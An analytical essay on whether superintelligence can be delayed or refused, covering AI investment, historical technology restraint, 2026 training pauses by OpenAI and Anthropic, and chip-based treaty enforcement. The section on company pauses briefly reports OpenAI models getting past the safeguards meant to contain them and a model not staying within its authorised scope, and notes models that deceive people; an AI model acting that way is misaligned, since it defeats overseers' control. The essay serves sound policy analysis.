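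On an earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's investors two reasons for building computing capacity early. Meta would be ready if superintelligence arrived soon, and if it took longer, the company would use the computing power to improve its existing business. In the worst case, Meta would slow construction until it had grown into what it had built. This plan is reassuring for shareholders because it doesn't depend on anyone being right about superintelligence. It also means that advertisers, who bought ads on Instagram only to sell their products, are helping to pay for the attempt to build superintelligence.

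Or the spending could be a bubble, in which investors pay more than any likely revenue can justify. The best evidence for this is that the share of companies reporting higher earnings has stayed flat, and that a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had already limited their use of AI. But 60% expected their companies to invest more over the next year, and customers have so far kept buying. Investors can also lose heavily on a technology that works, as many did on British railways in the late 1840s.

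The evidence suggests that the four large companies are mainly making ordinary investments, with an additional bet on AGI, while the laboratories depend more on that bet. This could still be a bubble, since a sensible business can build too much. A crash would probably delay superintelligence by years, but demand for useful models would remain, and cheap computing from bankrupt data centres might help whoever tried next.

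Prospect's essay gives another reason why money goes to general models and automation. Large technology companies know how to profit from automation and advertising, but are less sure how to profit from technology that makes workers more capable. Tax systems that favour capital over labour also encourage employers to automate. The popularity of ChatGPT as an aid to decisions is evidence that people also want technology that makes them more capable. But a company may earn less from helping an accountant than from replacing one, even if customers like both products, so what companies build doesn't simply reflect what people want.

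### Whether each step of autonomy leads to the next

People who expect unified agents can agree that nobody is trying to buy one. Customers have paid for chatbots, then for agents that write a program from one prompt, and each product made the next easier to sell. Like the company with the sales agent, customers might end up with a unified agent by buying one product after another.

Companies that use AI agents have a reason to reduce the time those agents spend waiting for people, and Anthropic is a good example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, these agents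 spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If they never had to wait, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time. Some of that waiting probably doesn't matter, because the person is asleep or has moved on, but a company that sees such a figure will want to reduce it.

A company can delegate more work to AI agents without letting them choose their own goals. At Anthropic, agents do much more of the work than before, but the company still pays people to decide which work is worth doing. Employees have built tools for monitoring many agents at once, and the share of agent sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Managers there now look for autonomy and judgement in new employees more than for technical expertise.

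Delegation doesn't always increase with experience either. On Anthropic's chat site, people who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a plain instruction, and their conversations succeeded more often. They may have learned where Claude needs help, or early users may be different from those who joined later. The usage data measure how much of a task people hand over but not who thought of the task, so they might not show a gradual move towards agents that choose their own work.

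## Whether societies have refused valuable technologies

Governments could forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, even if customers would pay for one. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a ban would last. They accept that governments can delay a technology or regulate its use, but think nobody can prevent its development if adopters would quickly gain a large economic or military advantage.

People who argue about this from history often mix up delays, partial limits and lasting refusals. England delayed mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A partial limit keeps a technology from some people or some uses, as most countries do with explosives. In a lasting refusal, nobody builds the technology, however long it has been possible. Someone who thinks researchers need 20 more years to make superintelligence safe only has to show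 that people can delay it, while someone who thinks it can never be safe has to show that a lasting refusal is possible.

### How people have collected the cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 technologies that people may have delayed, abandoned or chosen not to build, though many of the cases still need checking. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

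Maas includes technologies that looked promising but, for almost any reason, didn't happen, so some of his cases may have little to do with restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the poor batteries of the time explain it at least as well.

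AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. That excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then studies the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The group estimates that challenge trials could have been worth $1–10 trillion during the COVID-19 pandemic.

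In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts says its biggest doubt about these cases is that nobody knows who would have received the money. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer might have sold about as many doses either way, so it may have had little financial incentive to release one earlier.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, gives a looser list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, and calls her examples guesses. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to a technology. For example, Alexander Fleming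 noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

All three collections start from cases of apparent restraint. Without a matching list of failed attempts, nobody can calculate how often restraint works. If all 160 of Maas's cases were real successes, the success rate would be 80% out of 200 attempts but only 8% out of 2,000. Maas thinks there is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they turned down. Both biases make the lists a poor guide to the odds of restraint on AI. They matter much less to Barnett and colleagues' claim, which allows no exceptions, so one clear case of people forgoing a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages would refute it.

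### Cloned people and edited babies

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. In the 30 years since, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, although no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but it failed because governments couldn't agree whether to ban cloning for research as well, according to Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005). The UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (Arsanjani, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2017). The declaration has no legal force, and Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, calls its wording ambiguous.

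Technical difficulty may partly explain the absence of human cloning. Dushyanthen (2026) reports in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* that cloning remains inefficient and costly even in animals. Garrison Lovely writes in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025) that human cloning has been technically possible for over a decade. But Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* reports that scientists have cloned primates only from fetal cells, whereas they cloned Dolly from an adult cell. Cloning people might be easier by now, though, if researchers had been free to practise.

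Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, is a harder test because somebody has done it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR to create the first genetically modified babies, and China imprisoned him for three years. *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* surveys 106 countries and finds that 75 prohibit the practice, five of them with possible exceptions, and none permits it. The paper is by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group that worries about designer babies.

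Companies now want to reopen the question of editing human embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with hereditary diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to let regulators consider trials. If she succeeds, society will have delayed embryo editing rather than refused it. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that around 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss editing embryos, and that some were interested in smarter and stronger children as well as healthier ones. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules.

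### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

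One of the treaty's main sponsors broke it for about 20 years. Most other states seem to have kept their promise, but they gave up little by doing so. Biological weapons work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons gave their owners a far larger advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, including some that states only considered, and between 71% and 76% of them left no lasting arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

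In The Guardian, Lovely credits deliberate diplomacy, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty helped, but so did American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, and American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. A bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a plant that makes either is expensive and hard to hide.

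None of this prevented the invention. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks that without the wartime American project it is unclear "when or possibly even if an atomic bomb ever is built". It seems doubtful that the bomb would never have been built, because Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all began working on the problem during the war. A delay is more plausible, since few governments would have paid for something like the Manhattan Project in peacetime.

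### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. France kept building reactors. AI Impacts estimates that the countries that held back have lost between $1 billion and tens of billions of dollars a year, plus thousands of lives because of pollution from other power stations.

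The restrictions also made nuclear power less attractive in the long run. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would bring the cost from $5,000 to $2,560. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition left engineers with fewer plants to learn from, and costs stopped falling in this way. AI Impacts says safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. A country that delays a technology may therefore find it easier to keep refusing it, because the technology stays expensive.

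Regulators also had little reason to relent, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition, so nobody could export it without a licence. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written a free program called PGP that let anyone encrypt email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1993 the government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority decrypt them, but hardly anyone wanted it.

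Companies could generally export software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher with access to a lot of computers broke one in eight days. Banks and shops needed much longer keys to do business online, so the software that could be exported wasn't an adequate substitute. Barnett and colleagues say the controls collapsed within five years. That fits the Clipper Chip, but the government didn't lift most of the export restrictions until 2000, so the restrictions did delay the spread of strong encryption in commercial products.

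### The five cases compared

| | Cloning and heritable editing | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and speed of advantage | Large for some families; small and slow for a state | Uncertain, though fast to use | Enormous and immediate | Billions of dollars a year, over decades | Large for online business, within a few years |
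| Substitutes | Embryo screening, for many couples | Nuclear and conventional weapons | An ally's protection, for some states | Coal, gas and dams; later wind and solar | Weak encryption, which experts could break |
| Capable actors | Many laboratories and clinics | Dozens of states | A few dozen states | Dozens of states, few builders | Anyone with a computer |
| Visibility of violations | Low unless somebody talks | Low | Fairly high | Very high | Almost none |
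| Physical chokepoints | Few | Few | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Reactors and fuel | None |
| Result so far | No known clones; one known scientist edited babies | Most states abstained; the Soviet Union cheated | Nine states armed; most programmes ended | Some countries refused, others built | Delay, then failure |

Governments had the most trouble enforcing restrictions where violations were hard to see and there was nothing physical to control. Cloning is the exception, perhaps because few people want a clone badly enough to risk prison.

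### Whether the exceptions follow a rule

Barnett and colleagues respond to two of these cases. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams did the same job for nearly the same price. They also say cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to make a country more competitive, so one generation of abstaining proves little. Drago objects that they have narrowed their claim to exclude the exceptions.

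Both replies rely on facts that people could have checked beforehand. In 1970 anyone could look up the price of coal, and in 1996 everyone knew that a cloned baby would take about 20 years to grow up. So Barnett and colleagues have the beginnings of a testable rule, which predicts that people can refuse a technology if it has good substitutes or pays off slowly, but not otherwise.

The other three cases give it mixed support. Encryption fits, but it could be explained equally well by governments' inability to control what anyone can copy, whatever advantage it offers. Biological weapons fit badly, because the Soviet Union built them after promising to give them up, even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, about as good a substitute as a state could want.

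Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test because nothing else is comparable. They are right that nobody prevented the first bomb, or North Korea's. But most states that considered or started work on a bomb gave up a quick and overwhelming advantage. A defender of the rule can fairly say that Japan and West Germany had American protection instead, but Sweden belonged to no alliance and gave up its programme too. If Sweden's hope of Western help also qualifies as a substitute, it is hard to think of a case that would count against the rule.

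Defenders of the rule can therefore adjust it to fit the outcome unless they first define its terms, including what counts as a substitute. One testable version is that if AI that replaces workers would double a country's output relative to its rivals within ten years, at least one state or company will build it within ten years of being able to afford it, regardless of the law. If everyone who could build it held off for 30 years, this version would be false.

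It isn't obvious that AI would meet that condition. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, an economy with autonomous agents would take about 28 years to become twice as large as one that kept to tools at the median growth rates, or 19 years at the mean rates. Both are roughly a single generation, which Barnett and colleagues consider too short for judging cloning. They could reply that growth will be much faster, as it was in some of Sytsma's runs, or that armies will benefit before economies do. Either may be right, but the argument then depends on a forecast of what AI will do, which the history of other technologies can't supply.

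### Where AI fits

AI's likely advantage is larger than nuclear power's, because AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture more of the value than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering. Grace, however, argues that a superintelligence that would probably destroy whoever switched it on has no economic value to its builders, so they would build it only if they misjudged the danger. Her argument doesn't rule out that someone will build such a system, because builders may well make that mistake.

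Whether AI has substitutes depends on what people are trying to refuse. Very capable AI in general has no substitute. In most businesses, though, supervised agents with limited assignments can substitute for a unified agent. A ban on unified agents therefore looks more like a ban on nuclear power, which also has substitutes, than a ban on nuclear weapons, except in a war too fast for humans to supervise the agents.

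Few companies can afford to train a frontier model today, and Lovely suggests rules that would affect only developers able to spend more than $100 million on one training run. As training gets cheaper, these rules would fail to cover a growing number of capable developers.

A banned training run could be hard to recognise. AI Impacts points out that people soon notice when somebody starts building a nuclear power plant, but that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

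AI also has a physical chokepoint in the supply of advanced chips. A trained model, however, is a file. If it leaks or its developer publishes it, other people can copy it as easily as they copied PGP, although they still need chips to run it. Governments therefore have a much better chance of controlling the training of new models than of recalling old ones.

Maas identifies several conditions that helped people abandon technologies in the past: the work took a long time and earned nothing along the way, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI. The first two still are, since chatbots and coding agents bring in money and many companies compete to sell them, but the third may have changed. Lovely wrote in 2025 that large majorities of Americans reject superhuman AI in polls, and that opposition to AI had grown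 as people saw more of it. They might not vote on the issue, but public opposition was enough to stop nuclear reactors in Italy.

History gives good reason to think people could delay superintelligence. It also suggests that partial limits are possible, including limits on the form a technology takes. For example, governments have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, while armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. A ban on unified agents that left other AI alone would be similar, though armies gave up little because they had plenty of other weapons.

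There is much less evidence that societies have permanently refused a valuable technology. Human cloning comes closest, but few people want it and it is still difficult. AI Impacts adds that partly limiting a technology, which is the usual outcome, may not be enough for AI. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves the risk. But if one superintelligence could endanger everyone, a treaty that limited superintelligence to nine owners would fail.

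If 38 states could each build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 97% chance of never building one, the chance that all of them would refrain would be only 31%. With five capable states, it would be 86%. Real states watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but a lasting refusal would be far easier while few of them could get enough chips to build a superintelligence.

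## Whether AI developers and governments can slow down

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their most important training. If the strictest form of determinism were true, they shouldn't have been able to choose to do so. But Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and people who think competition removes the choice would still expect companies to pause occasionally, provided they restarted before a rival overtook them. The pauses are therefore evidence against these milder views only if the companies held back long enough to lose something they couldn't quickly regain.

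### What the companies held back

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks the company stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

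OpenAI paused again in September, this time suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both pauses came after OpenAI's models had got past the safeguards meant to contain them. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

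Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

| When | What the company held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Security incident |
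| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment first |

These delays are short compared with the pace of growth in computing. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grows by about 7% in 11 days and 30% in six weeks. But the delays are long compared with the leads that companies have over each other. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half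 of it in six weeks. So a company that delays can lose much of its lead and still give everyone else very little extra time.

Anthropic's delay is also partial. Its smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. If they stay there, these reassignments could slow the company down for longer than the six weeks. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

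Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and announced the postponement 11 days later. Its financial interests didn't prevent the delay, but with that much new money it could afford one, so this is weak evidence about what it would do if it were short of cash and falling behind.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and proposed three steps:

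1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while watching for cheating.

Anthropic committed to the first step. The second may need a change in the law, because competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking competition rules. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for work on safety.

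Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first asked for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study how that happens and how to stop it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic's own delay is only about a ninth of a year. His argument about research is good, but it omits the financial cost of a pause, which has grown since 2023 because the companies now have far more revenue to lose and far more data centres to pay for.

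Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and supported giving independent evaluators access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was more cautious, and in July he had proposed a standards body to test every company's frontier models (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had already delayed its own Muse model over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A general slowdown adds less if every company can be trusted to hold back a dangerous model, but a company that delays a release may still be using the model internally to build the next one.

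Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, distrusts Amodei's whole slowdown proposal. In Goertzel (2026), *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, he finds much of what Amodei says reasonable but thinks sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. The criticism has some merit, because a company near the front gains from any rule that makes it harder to overtake. Such a rule could still reduce the risk, though, and Amodei's would apply only to frontier companies, leaving smaller ones free to catch up.

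On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each became more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. Regulators could block a training run as well as a release. Under the speed limit, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, though it could still use the model for safety work during that time. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. To control the overall pace, Amodei wants an agency to set capability thresholds that a model may pass only if its safety has improved to match, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no numbers.

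OpenAI wants evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety methods improve. As a common yardstick it suggests perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that scaling laws predict:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, meaning it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If ten times the computation lowers the loss to 2.13, perplexity falls to 8.4. Companies can calculate perplexity with little computation, and they can use it to compare models if they agree on the text and how to count its tokens. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so a developer could use reasoning training to make a model far better at research or hacking without changing its perplexity much. The other tests would be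 needed to detect that improvement, and OpenAI's models already do better on them every few months.

### What voters and campaigners want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

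A year later, the AP-NORC poll found the same figure, 64%, for Americans who think AI has been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The two results measure different opinions, since someone can think AI is moving too fast because of job losses or fake videos and have no opinion about superintelligence. The institute's question was directly about superhuman AI, but the institute campaigns for limits, and its headline figure counts both people who would allow superintelligence under some conditions and people who never would.

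Votes are better evidence than polls of how much people care. In one exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity and water, just as people who opposed a reactor were often thinking about their own town. If enough places refuse data centres, whatever their reasons, that could slow down AI training.

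Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

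### What governments have agreed to

President Trump has refused to impose a slowdown. In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said people had to watch it carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September he had signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which AP describes as mostly about measures such as internal and external audits. Audits don't slow development by themselves, but they could make a later limit on its pace easier to enforce.

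*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That isn't enough to make law against the president's wishes. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans have introduced their own proposals to slow AI down, so that support is possible.

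The U.S. agreement with China is less relevant to superintelligence than the White House's name for it suggests. The two countries agreed to exchange views and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating about machines that outperform people at everything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

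Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and, according to Bessent, agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This could matter a great deal for unified agents, because the incentive to remove human approval is strongest in a fast war. But neither government has put the agreement in writing or explained how the other could verify it.

### What the United States would lose by slowing down alone

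Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down considerably without losing its lead. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and would be further behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models, for instance by training on their answers.

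The article's main estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Chinese laboratories make up about half of that by learning from American models. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds about three and a quarter months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would therefore lose about three months of their lead and still be ahead.

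Delaying the public release of finished models would shrink the American lead even less, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy. But Amodei worries most about progress inside the American laboratories, which this delay wouldn't slow.

ChinaTalk's argument is persuasive for a partial slowdown of some months but much weaker for a ban, because a country that stops completely will eventually lose any lead. The estimate also depends on keeping chips out of China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted ones to China. Amodei wants stricter export controls along with coordination. Stricter controls make sense if America has to slow down alone, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that the real aim is to keep China behind. Goertzel says Beijing dismissed Amodei's September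 essay as a "Cold War playbook".

### How governments could enforce a limit

Chips give governments something physical to control. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make nearly all the leading AI chips. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and check that each one had gone to a registered data centre.

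MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor runs above 10^22. By common estimates, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, so the ceiling lies between them, far below the largest runs of 2026. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent computing power, would have to keep them in a registered, monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training.

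Suppose a company wants to train a translation system with 10^23 operations on 1,000 H100s. In practice each chip manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run should take

10^23 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. The company declares this and gets a licence. If the electricity meter shows that the chips worked flat out for a month, they have done about ten times the declared amount and reached the ceiling. Inspectors could discover this without reading the company's code, though they would need a closer look to tell training from ordinary use of a finished model.

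By the same numbers, someone could cheat with a thousand hidden chips, which would also reach the ceiling in a month. With cooling, they would use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, which would be easy to hide on an industrial estate. But they couldn't match a frontier developer, because a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take them about 40 years. A secret project of that size would need tens of thousands of chips and as much power as a town, and foreign intelligence services would have a good chance of noticing it.

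Better algorithms are a more serious threat to the treaty than hidden buildings. If they cut the computation required sixfold a year, after two years the thousand chips would need about 13 months instead of 40 years. The ceiling would have to keep falling, and the ban on research would have to work. That ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop an idea on a whiteboard. But they can't easily test it at scale without a lot of chips, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement in algorithms depended on scale, so a limit on chips might also slow research.

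The treaty also has to deal with the millions of chips that companies have already bought and with trained models that anyone can download. It would give inspectors power over a large industry and over what scientists may study. People who fear concentrated power have good reason to dislike that, even if they also fear superintelligence.

### Inability and unwillingness

By early December 2026, rival developers had announced no joint slowdown that outsiders could verify. They may be unable to slow down together, or unwilling, and the record so far is better evidence of unwillingness. No government has tried and failed to enforce a limit on large training runs, and the United States has declined to try.

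AI companies have a better excuse than governments for not slowing down, because competition law may prevent them from agreeing on a pace of development. If Congress exempted them and they still reached no agreement, they could no longer blame the law. If they did agree and one company secretly broke the agreement while evaluators were on site, that would be evidence that such agreements don't work.

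So far the evaluators can't see enough to provide that evidence. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, because the laboratories want to protect their trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems but said they had not verified the company's repairs. Both problems look solvable. Banks also have secrets, but they let supervisors work inside their offices.

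Thezvi also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it covered every relevant country and company. Amodei gives three reasons against a halt: authoritarian states might build superintelligent AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. Only the first concerns competition. If he would still refuse a pause that everyone observed, then he is choosing to build superintelligent AI, though competition affects how fast he does it.

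Anthropic's delay will be a small test of whether a developer can slow down. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. If it keeps waiting while a rival releases a better model, it will have shown that a frontier developer can put its own standard ahead of its competitive position. If it starts on time, outsiders will learn something only if the evaluators can say whether it met the standard.
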